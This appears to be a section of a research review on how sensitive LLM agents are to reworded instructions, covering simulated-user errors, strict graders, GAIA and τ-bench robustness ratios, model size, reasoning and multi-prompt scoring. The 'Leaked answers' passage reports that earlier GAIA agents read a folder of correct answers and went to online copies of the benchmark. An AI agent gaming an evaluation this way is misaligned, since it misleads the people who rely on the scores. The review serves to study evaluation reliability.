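Barres and colleagues also had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulated customer. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. An error is critical if it makes the task impossible to complete, for example when the simulated customer asks for something that contradicts the customer's goal.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any simulator error | Critical error |
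|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The telecom simulator made fewer mistakes, probably because it operates a simulated phone and can check facts such as whether airplane mode is on. The airline and retail simulators have only the written instruction, so a rewrite can mislead them more easily.

These conversations used the original instructions. No published study appears to compare simulator errors before and after rewording, which is a serious gap in the evidence from customer-service tasks. Suppose critical simulator errors rose from 13% to 20% of conversations, and the agent succeeded in 80% of the rest both times. Its success rate would fall from about 70% to 64%, which would look just like moderate sensitivity to wording.

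Other benchmarks have more reliable simulators. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where the simulated user is a developer, annotators found no fault in 97.5% of dialogues when the simulator revised its messages before sending them, compared with 82.5% when it didn't. *BizAgentBench* (2026) rewrote its simulator's prompt to specify the order of the customer's actions, and violations of the conversation rules fell from 4 of 50 tasks to none. These figures suggest that careful design can remove most simulator errors, but also show that the wording of the simulator's prompt matters.

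*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point gap is about as large as many of the drops other studies attribute to rewording.

The researchers also tested a small change to the simulator's prompt, telling it to use words like "please" and "sorry" sparingly. Across 18 tasks with five runs each, the success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three runs. A task changes difficulty level whenever its number of successes out of five changes, and eleven tasks did. The researchers present this as evidence of sensitivity to the prompt. But by a rough calculation, rerunning the original prompt would change the level of seven to ten tasks by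 chance, so this test doesn't show that the new line had any effect.

Their experiment with real people is more informative. Participants received the same task instructions and put the requests in their own words. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It can't be attributed to wording alone, because participants also decided what to mention and when. But it is as large as the drops from artificial rewrites, and the standard simulator doesn't reproduce this variation among users. The simulator used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, about twice the rate for people.

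It isn't clear whether people or simulators cause a larger share of the failures when they play the user. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found the opposite on τ²-bench, where the user caused 21% of the failures with people and 35% of those with a simulator running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

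Testers could avoid the problem by removing the simulator. Barres and colleagues ran their telecom tasks in a mode where the agent gets a written summary of the customer's problem and controls all the tools. Rewording that summary would show how the new phrasing affects the agent alone.

### Graders that require exact wording

A grader can also fail an agent for responding reasonably to an unfamiliar phrasing, such as by asking what "my plan" refers to. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) notes that the official score for one function-calling test treats a clarifying question as a failed turn. When a scripted user answered the questions, 29 of the 101 affected conversations passed, up from 11.

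More often, the grader rejects a correct answer because of how the model expresses it. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that changed the wording and the requested answer format. They compared the usual automatic grading with grading by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

The usual method for multiple-choice questions was likelihood scoring. The tester doesn't have the model write an answer, but counts the option it assigns the highest probability as its choice. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates on ARC-Challenge science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

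Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average correlation between different templates' rankings, where 1 means that every template ranked the models the same way. The multiple-choice rows cover the four open models, and the MATH row covers all seven.

| Benchmark | Usual grading | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
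| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH scores hardly changed because the automatic grader could already accept correct answers in unexpected forms. It simplifies expressions and checks whether two answers are mathematically equal. A tester can therefore use a grader that recognises equivalent answers instead of a language model as judge.

However, the multiple-choice comparison changes the answer format as well as the grader. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, while the judge grades an answer the model has written. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer.

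Even when people judged the answers, wording still mattered on individual questions. They checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and on 73% of the questions the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat this as a sign of stability, and average accuracy was stable, but on the other 27% a user could get a right or wrong answer depending on the phrasing.

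Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, came closer to testing agents than Hua and colleagues, who didn't test any. They gave nine models 200 single requests, each to be turned into a correct tool call. Rewording the requests lowered every model's score, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points.

| Model | Original requests | Reworded requests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
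| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 points |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 points |

One request asked for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the rewording changed the location to "Miami,FL". The models called the right tool with the location "Miami, FL". The grader marked the call wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL", even though "FL" alone is a worse answer than "Miami, FL".

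Mismatched values like this made up 70% to 90% of the errors, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that the grading caused most of the failures. That range is better treated as an upper limit on grading errors, because a mismatched value can also be a real mistake, such as a wrong date. Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If every mismatched call was correct, only about 4 to 10 of those 35 failures were genuine, and rewording may have done no harm. If half the mismatches were real mistakes, roughly 19 to 23 of the failures were genuine, and most of those would not have occurred with the original requests.

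The grader compared the text of each call with a list and never ran the call. The benchmark's later multi-turn tasks avoid this problem. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) explains that success in these tasks depends on the final state of the environment, so an agent can use any form of a value that the tools accept.

### How far the grading explanation reaches

Strict answer matching could explain some of the drop that Rabanser and colleagues measured on GAIA, which requires exact answers. A casually worded question might prompt a casual answer, such as "about 2 million" instead of the full number. Regrading the saved answers with a more flexible grader would show how often this happened.

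The explanation works less well for the airline tasks, where success depends mainly on the final state of the database. If an agent booked the wrong flight, a more generous reading of its messages wouldn't change the booking. τ-bench also checks whether the agent's replies contain any information the customer asked for, but this text matching is unlikely to account for the 13- and 15-point drops of the two Gemini Pro models.

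A faulty simulated user could have contributed to the airline drops, but GAIA has no simulated user. Blaming the test system for both results therefore requires a different explanation for each benchmark. Both could be partly right, but it would be a coincidence if they produced drops of similar size in agents that were insensitive to wording.

The task-state study graded the same runs in two ways. The main scoring counts a step as performed if its code appears in the agent's reply, even if the agent quotes the code while refusing to do the step. The second scoring ignores codes inside refusals, which raised the plain conversation's success rate with template wording from 41% to 58%. But rewording did about the same harm to the scaffolds that use the matcher under both scorings. With instructions alone, success fell from 92% to 58% under the main scoring and from 95% to 67% under the second.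 With blocking added, it fell from 100% to 78% under both.

Coding benchmarks run the program against hidden tests, so an agent doesn't lose marks for how it describes a fix. Rewording RealSWE's complete bug reports also didn't lower success on average, so there was no average drop that a grader could have caused.

The household results from ALFWorld are the hardest to attribute to the test system. ALFWorld has no simulated customer, and if an agent leaves a book on the dining table because the instruction called it a novel, a more lenient grader wouldn't help.

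## Whether stronger models are less sensitive

The test system doesn't cause all the losses from rewording, so some must come from the models, and stronger models might lose less. "Stronger" can mean more successful on the benchmark, larger, or newer, perhaps with training to reason at length before acting. These qualities don't always go together. Rabanser and colleagues class Gemini 3.5 Flash as an "efficient" model, built for speed and low cost, but it answers more GAIA questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

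### More successful agents

Early results on GAIA suggested that more successful agents are less sensitive. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first round, the three agents that succeeded on more than 60% of questions had prompt robustness ratios of 0.87 to 0.94. The six that succeeded on less than 35% had ratios of 0.60 to 0.84.

The pattern is much weaker in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's later table of 15 agents. The five agents that scored above 60% have ratios from 0.77 to 0.96, with an average of 0.88. The seven that scored below 35% have a lower average, 0.80, but their ratios run from 0.66 to 1.00, which means one of them lost nothing.

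The airline tasks show no such pattern. The table gives the correlation between an agent's success rate and its ratio, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

| Round | GAIA | τ-bench airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.57 (12 agents) | 0.09 (13 agents) |
| Later | 0.42 (15 agents) | about −0.3 (15 agents) |

None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, although the earlier GAIA figure comes very close. The last one is approximate because some of its data is reconstructed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists each agent's average over the two benchmarks, so an agent's score on one can be calculated from its score on the other. For example, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports a 20.5% success rate on the airline tasks, and the model's average is 16.7%, so its GAIA rate must be 12.9%. The same arithmetic gives approximate airline ratios for agents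 whose separate results are missing.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest why wording might matter more on GAIA. An airline agent has a limited set of valid actions, so it may still choose the right ones after slightly misreading a request. A research agent that misreads a question may start a completely different web search, and its errors may build up with each step. If so, a better model has more room to show an advantage on GAIA. The evidence on whether errors build up is unclear, though. The paper's main text reports no systematic relationship between robustness and question difficulty, but a figure caption describes prompt robustness as an exception.

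### The same results on three scales

The GAIA trend also depends on how the loss is measured. Agents with few successes look more fragile by the ratio but less fragile in percentage points. The five agents above 60% lost about 9 points on average, while the seven below 35% lost about 5. Success rate has a correlation of 0.40 with points lost, almost the same as its correlation with the ratio. More successful agents therefore kept a larger share of their successes, but their number of failures also rose more.

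Percentage points have the opposite bias. Claude 3 Haiku can't lose more than 12.9 points on GAIA, however badly it copes with rewording. Odds, the number of successes per failure, are fairer to agents at both ends:

odds = success rate / (1 − success rate).

Rewriting the questions lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's odds of success (successes per failure) from 3.8 to 2.3, a fall of 40%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.148 to 0.093, a fall of 37%. Measured by odds, the two models are about equally sensitive. Their success rates suggest a large difference, since Gemini kept 88% of its original rate and Haiku kept 66%. On average, agents with success rates above 60% kept 67% of their original odds, and those below 35% kept 75%.

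Odds are the better measure if rewording makes every question somewhat harder, and the ratio is better if rewording makes the agent misread a fixed share of requests, whatever their difficulty. The published totals don't show which is closer to what happens. A company choosing an agent can simply compare success rates on reworded requests, which already combine skill and sensitivity. Gemini 3.5 Flash still succeeded on about 70% of the reworded GAIA questions, compared with less than 9% for Claude 3 Haiku.

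The cap on the ratio makes the advantage of strong agents look slightly larger. Assuming three runs per question, chance would lower the average capped ratio by about 0.03 for the weaker group and 0.01 for the stronger one even if wording had no effect. This difference of about 0.02 is too small to explain the whole gap between 0.80 and 0.88.

### Newer releases

Sensitivity is more clearly related to release date than to success rate, at least on GAIA. The table lists the nine agents that can be identified, most of them from published success rates. The two Claude Opus models can be told apart because Rabanser and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as well calibrated and Opus 4.7 as underconfident. The airline ratios for these two models are approximate.

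| Model | Released | GAIA success | GAIA ratio | GAIA drop | Airline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 4 points | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 points | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 points | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68.5% | 0.77 | 16 points | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 9 points | 0.87 |
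| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 11 points | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 73.3% | 0.96 | 3 points | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 points | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 points | 0.92 |

Each of the four 2026 models had a higher GAIA ratio than the earlier model from the same product line. Three of the four also improved in both percentage points and odds, but Gemini Pro got slightly worse. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is the most convincing because it is large on every scale and far greater than run-to-run variation would produce. Both models also received the same paraphrases, so flawed paraphrases can't explain why Opus 4.5 lost 16 points and Opus 4.7 only 3.

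The four 2026 models show less improvement when compared with all the older agents. Their average ratio on GAIA was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the other eleven, but both groups kept about the same share of their odds (71% and 70%). On the airline tasks, the average ratio was about 0.90 for the 2026 models and 0.91 for the others. The evidence for progress therefore comes mainly from comparing successive models in the same line on one benchmark.

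Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the latest models "generally show modest improvements" in handling paraphrases. They also list robustness on GAIA among the few aspects of reliability that clearly improved over time. This improvement may not show in the overall reliability score. Opus 4.7 handled reworded GAIA questions much better than Opus 4.5, but its overall score was slightly lower (0.84 versus 0.85) because its stated confidence matched its results less well.

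The tracker includes no model released after May 2026, and the team says it hadn't yet been able to test Claude Opus 4.8. The tracker's results therefore don't cover the strongest current models.

### Leaked answers and familiar questions

Some of the earlier GAIA agents could have found the answers without solving the tasks. While reviewing its software, the Princeton team found that the agent had access to a folder containing the correct answers. In many cases, agents also went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team has since removed the answers from the folder, blocked common online copies, and removed the benchmark's name from file paths.

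These leaks could have distorted the ratios in either direction. An agent that read an answer file on disk would look robust, because the file is just as useful after rewording. An agent that searched the web for a question's exact text might find a copy of the benchmark but miss it when searching for a casual rewrite, so it would look sensitive to wording even if it understood both versions equally well. The later results are therefore more trustworthy, and they show a weaker link between success and robustness.

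Models may also have seen GAIA questions during training. A model that has memorised a question's original wording may answer that version from memory but have to work out the answer to a paraphrase. Newer models are more likely to have seen the questions, so this effect should make them look more sensitive, yet Opus 4.7 was less sensitive than Opus 4.5. However, a model that has memorised a question very well might recognise a paraphrase from a few key words, which would make the model look less sensitive. Testing newly written questions in several phrasings before publishing them would avoid both problems.

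### Larger models

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Rabanser and colleagues compare product tiers instead. They find that robustness generally improves with size, but for rewording alone, Google's models don't follow this pattern consistently. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash was slightly ahead on the airline tasks. In the next generation, Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a higher ratio than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks. Those two models came out three months apart, so they differ in age as well as size.

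Models with published sizes allow a cleaner comparison, although most of the evidence comes from single questions. Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues built from existing question sets, includes open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It groups edits into four kinds:

- word-level edits, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words;
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt;
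- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
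| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Larger models handled word-level edits only a little better. Making Qwen eight times larger reduced its loss from 9.3 to 7.5 points. In a separate test, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B mostly kept falling as the researchers added more typos. Size made more difference in how the Llama models handled padding, but the middle Qwen model handled it much worse than the smallest one. Paraphrases hurt the open models so little that larger models had little room to do better.

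Romanou and colleagues argue that these results challenge the belief that scale will remove sensitivity to wording. Their evidence supports this for word-level edits, since the most harmful ones lowered every model's score by at least 6.5 points on average. The evidence is weaker for harmless formatting, because both commercial models handled padding much better than any open model. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on paraphrases, so even a leading model is not necessarily robust to rewording, though more reasoning might have reduced the loss.

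Model size also made little difference to the share of variance that Brittlebench attributes to phrasing. That share was about half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model that is guessing will often change its answer after any edit, so part of the share may reflect how many questions are difficult for the model.

The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters differ in age but not size. The newer one, Llama 3.3, lost an average of 4.2 points across the four kinds of edit, compared with 5.7 for Llama 3.1. It lost less to padding and added context, but slightly more to word-level edits and paraphrases. A newer model can therefore be less sensitive on average without being larger.

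Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both Brittlebench and the Princeton study. Its score fell by 0.4 points on Brittlebench's paraphrased multiple-choice questions, but by 16 points when Princeton tested it as an agent on reworded GAIA tasks. Princeton's rewrites included typos and fragments as well as paraphrases, and the agent had to search for its answers instead of choosing from a list. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the larger drop, but it does show that a model that is robust on exam questions isn't necessarily robust as an agent.

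Other comparisons by size are also mixed. Bogavelli and colleagues found that rearranging the prompt hurt Llama 3.1 8B far more than GPT-5.2, but Su and colleagues found no benefit from a larger Llama. Among the household agents, the two sizes of GiGPO lost almost the same share of their successes.

Small models may also have more trouble answering in the format required for grading. If an edit to the instructions makes this harder, strict grading would exaggerate how much size reduces sensitivity.

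### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before acting could detect that "end my plan" has two possible meanings and check the account before choosing a tool. Rabanser and colleagues find that reasoning models are generally more reliable, but their comparison covers several aspects of reliability and includes models that differ in age and training, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps with reworded requests.

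Brittlebench tested reasoning more directly by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the same questions with and without instructions to reason step by step. Adding typos and extra spaces and deleting common words such as "the" lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. The paper describes this 0.41-point improvement as a 17% reduction, but it is 15% of the 2.79-point loss.

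Reasoning therefore raised accuracy more than it reduced sensitivity. One reason may be that the edits also affected the reasoning. A language model judge rated the reasoning on edited questions as worse, and lower ratings correlated with lower accuracy. If a model misreads a request, longer reasoning may build on that mistake.

An agent can also gather new information between stages of reasoning, which a model answering an exam question can't do. The best available comparison for agents is very rough. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives a ratio of 0.89 with high reasoning effort, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives 0.87 at the standard setting. The results come from different rounds, and a difference of 0.02 on 26 tasks could easily be due to chance. Running one model at several reasoning settings with the same rewrites would be a much better comparison.

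### Training for varied wording

Developers can address this sensitivity without waiting for larger models by training a model on many phrasings of each task. In reinforcement learning, the agent might practise "cancel my subscription" in one run and "end my plan" in the next, and receive the same reward whenever it closes the right account. An agent that relies on a habit suited to only one phrasing then earns less reward. For example, a household agent asked for a novel would miss the reward if it kept waiting for an object labelled "novel" when taking the book would complete the chore.

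Training data has to vary in wording as well as tasks. In the robot studies, training OpenVLA-OFT on more tasks didn't help it handle paraphrases, but including paraphrases in the training data did help the small model in *CoTinyVLA*. Neither result shows how large the benefit would be for an office agent.

Consistency training goes further by comparing the model's behaviour on two phrasings directly. It adds a penalty when the two differ:

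total loss = task loss + λ × *D*(*p*, *p*′).

Here *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities for its next output under the original and reworded instructions, *D* measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose that after "cancel my subscription" a model gives a 95% probability to the cancellation tool and 5% to the tool that changes tiers. After "end my plan" the probabilities are 70% and 30%. A common choice for *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

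0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ 0.20.

Training lowers this number by bringing the second pair of probabilities closer to the first. The trainer usually keeps the first pair fixed, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by becoming less certain about the original request. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the method needs only two instructions that should lead to the same behaviour, not a correct answer for every example.

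That is also its main weakness. If the model chooses the wrong tool for the original request, it learns from the penalty to make the same mistake with the paraphrase. Faulty paraphrases could do more damage. If a training set paired "cancel my subscription" with "pause my subscription", the model would learn to ignore a difference that matters to the customer. When a rewrite is ambiguous, the agent should ask a question, but the penalty would push it to act as if the request were clear.

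Applying the penalty to a whole agent run is harder because, after the first tool call, the two runs may contain different information, and different next steps can both be correct. The trainer can compare the two versions at a step where everything except the instruction is the same, or reward both runs for reaching the same end state.

Training an agent to cope with changes to tools, such as new names, shouldn't count as evidence that it can handle reworded requests. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 lost no successes when the Princeton team changed formats and made small edits to the questions, but it lost 27% of its successes with the naturalistic rewrites.

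Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the large recent improvements in calibration and safety, but can't confirm this because the companies disclose too little about their methods. This lack of disclosure also makes it impossible to tell whether Opus 4.7 handles rewording better because of varied training instructions, greater general ability, or something else.

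A fair test of such training would use kinds of phrasing that weren't in the training data. The results would also include success on the original wording, because the ratio can improve when the agent gets worse. If training lowers success on the original instructions from 80% to 70%, and success on paraphrases stays at 68%, the ratio rises from 0.85 to 0.97.

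## What a score from one phrasing can and cannot show

Most agent benchmarks state each task in one phrasing and publish one success rate, a single-prompt score. The score measures how the agent does on those exact texts. Readers usually want to know how it would do more broadly, such as when customers make the same requests in their own words. That depends partly on whether rewording raises success on some tasks and lowers it on others, or moves all of them in the same direction.

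### Effects that average out and effects that don't

When 100 people each write one of a benchmark's 100 tasks, each phrasing raises or lowers the agent's chance of success on its task, compared with the average over all reasonable phrasings of that task. If these effects are independent and have standard deviation σ, the sum of *n* of them has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* gives their average effect on the score, which has standard deviation √(*n*σ²)/*n* = σ/√*n*. If σ were 20 percentage points, for example, the standard deviation for 100 tasks would be 20/√100 = 2 points.

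Now suppose one person writes a single template for all 100 tasks. If the template lowers the chance of success by *a* points on every task, its effects across *n* tasks sum to *na* and average to *a*. For example, a 5-point effect still averages 5 points whether the benchmark has 100 tasks or 10,000.

For a fixed set of *n* tasks, with *m* phrasings of each and *r* runs per phrasing, the two kinds of effect and run-to-run variation combine as

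Var(score) = σ²_shared / *m* + σ²_specific / (*nm*) + σ²_run / (*nmr*).

The first term doesn't contain *n*, so only more templates can shrink it.

A tester who ignores that term gets a narrower interval with more data, but the interval may be centred on the wrong value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. When one model judged the comparisons using one prompt, the usual 95% interval contained the correct value about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000. The error shared across comparisons came from the choice of judge as well as the prompt.

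Real benchmarks have both kinds of effect. ALFWorld builds its instructions from 12 templates, so an agent's trouble with one template affects every chore that uses it. Many people wrote the GitHub issues in SWE-bench, so the effects of their individual writing habits partly cancel out. But most of those issues are formal and thorough, so an agent that does better with that style has an advantage on most of them.

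A tester can measure the shared part by running all the tasks in several templates and comparing the averages. When *Hidden Measurement Error* did this with four prompts for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. With that prompt excluded, prompt effects accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

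### Estimating average success

Rewording can also shift most models' scores in a predictable direction. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models scored higher with the original questions than with the paraphrases, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training.

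If the original wording usually gives higher scores, a single-prompt score overestimates success on reworded requests, and adding more tasks in the same style won't correct this. The median drop of about 9 points on GAIA is an example of this bias. A company could estimate the bias for its own agent by rewriting a random sample of tasks the way its customers write and measuring the average drop in score. It could then subtract that drop from the published score.

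The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Similarly, a score can be a precise estimate of success with the published wording but an imprecise one of success with the wordings people use.

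### Ranking two agents

If a template lowers two agents' scores by 5 points each, their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change only if the template affects the two scores differently. When the template's effect on each score has standard deviation σ and the two effects have correlation ρ, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With the illustrative numbers above and a correlation of 0.8, the shared effects contribute 3.2 points of uncertainty to the gap and the task-specific effects 1.3, which combine to 3.4. A gap of less than about twice that, or 7 points, would be too small to generalize to other phrasings. If the two agents' effects were unrelated, the threshold would be about 15 points. Run-to-run variation raises both thresholds. A tester who uses several phrasings can estimate the uncertainty in the gap directly from how much the gap varies between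 them. If the lead switches from one agent to the other when the phrasing changes, the scores are weak evidence that either agent is better.

Studies of single questions seem to give conflicting results on how stable model rankings are. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the template shared by all the questions in a task. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid templates under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. Lunardi and colleagues found that the rankings on original and paraphrased questions agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models, a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs swap places.

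The way the two studies reworded questions could explain much of this disagreement. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, so the effects of good and bad phrasings largely cancelled out over thousands of questions. Mizrahi and colleagues used templates, so a bad one affected every question in its task. The models in the Lunardi study also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and most pairs of models were too far apart to swap ranks. Mizrahi and colleagues reported the most extreme pairs among many templates, each tested on 100 questions, so chance probably exaggerated the reversals.

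Agents have shown both patterns, since a 10-point lead disappeared on ALFWorld-Para's paraphrases, while the reordering in RealSWE involved agents with nearly equal scores.

### Predicting one user's request

The task-specific effects of phrasing average out over a benchmark, but not for a customer who sends one request. In the illustration, the customer's phrasing still raises or lowers the chance of success by about 20 points, even if the benchmark score is accurate to within 2 points.

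The score also doesn't show how failures are spread across phrasings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting three kinds of accuracy: the share of questions a model answers correctly in every phrasing, its average accuracy across phrasings, and the share it answers correctly in at least one.

| Agent | Every phrasing | Average | At least one phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 70 of 100 tasks however they are phrased | 70% | 70% | 70% |
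| Solves every task, but in only 7 of 10 phrasings | 0% | 70% | 100% |

When the second agent fails a request, the customer can often get it to succeed by rewording the request. Rewording never helps with the first agent, but the company can find the 30 tasks it fails and send them to a person.

The outer columns depend on the number of phrasings and on luck. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on every run, whatever the wording, and tried five phrasings once each, it would succeed on all five only 59% of the time. Running one phrasing repeatedly shows how much of the shortfall is due to chance. Lunardi and colleagues largely avoided this chance variation by always taking the model's most probable answer. Even so, across six wordings, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions on average.

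### Scoring across many phrasings

Mizrahi and colleagues call for multi-prompt evaluation, which means testing each task in many phrasings and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose of the evaluation. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 200 instruction templates per task on average and checked them by hand. They tested 16 open models, and four OpenAI models in a smaller experiment.

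| Measure | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | Mean over all phrasings | Reporting how a new model does in general |
| Maximum performance | Result with the best phrasing | Building a product with one fixed prompt |
| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − average) | Seeing how close typical phrasings come to the best one |
| Combined score | Saturation × maximum | Choosing a model for many applications or for a chatbot |

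The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score across phrasings, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation is 1 − (0.74 − 0.17) = 0.43, and its combined score is 0.43 × 0.74 = 0.32.

For an agent that receives requests in customers' own words, the average is the most useful of these measures. Customers don't know which phrasing works best, so few of them will get the maximum success rate. The maximum is more relevant to text the developer controls, such as the standing instructions in a scaffold. But when a developer tries many phrasings, the best one may have scored highest partly by luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the choice on new examples.

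A less obvious flaw is that the combined score, which is meant to reward robustness, can be higher for the less consistent of two agents with the same average. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time with every phrasing gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agent that also averages 50% but reaches 75% with its best phrasing gets 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, although customers would succeed equally often with both.

Hand-checking the paraphrases barely changed the model rankings, even though 10% to 16% of the generated templates were faulty. Checking still matters for measuring how far scores drop, because faulty paraphrases can lower every model's score without changing the order. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the measures are more useful today than the effect sizes.

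### How many phrasings and how many runs

No published study appears to establish how many phrasings an agent benchmark needs. For a fixed number of runs, however, replacing repeats with new phrasings reduces the variance. The last term of the variance formula depends only on the total number of runs, *nmr*, so it stays the same while the other two terms shrink.

The next table gives the uncertainty in an agent's score from 1,000 runs on 100 tasks. It uses the same illustrative effects, 5 points shared and 20 points per task. It also assumes a standard deviation of 40 points between runs, which corresponds to an 80% chance of success. The last column assumes that each task has its own paraphrases and that these share no effect.

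| Phrasings per task | Runs per phrasing | Error with shared templates | Error with separate paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

Running ten phrasings once each gives the most precise average, but the tester can't tell whether differences in score come from wording or chance. Running five phrasings twice each makes this possible with little loss of precision, so it is a sensible default when the tester wants to know both the average and the effect of wording.

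A tester who can run each task only once can still use several templates by assigning them to tasks at random. In the illustration, 100 runs with one template have an error of 6.7 points, and 100 runs spread evenly over ten templates have an error of 4.7 points. Mizrahi and colleagues did something similar to limit the cost of testing the OpenAI models. They drew a random paraphrase for each question and repeated the procedure 20 times. When comparing agents, the tester should use the same assignment of templates to tasks for all of them.

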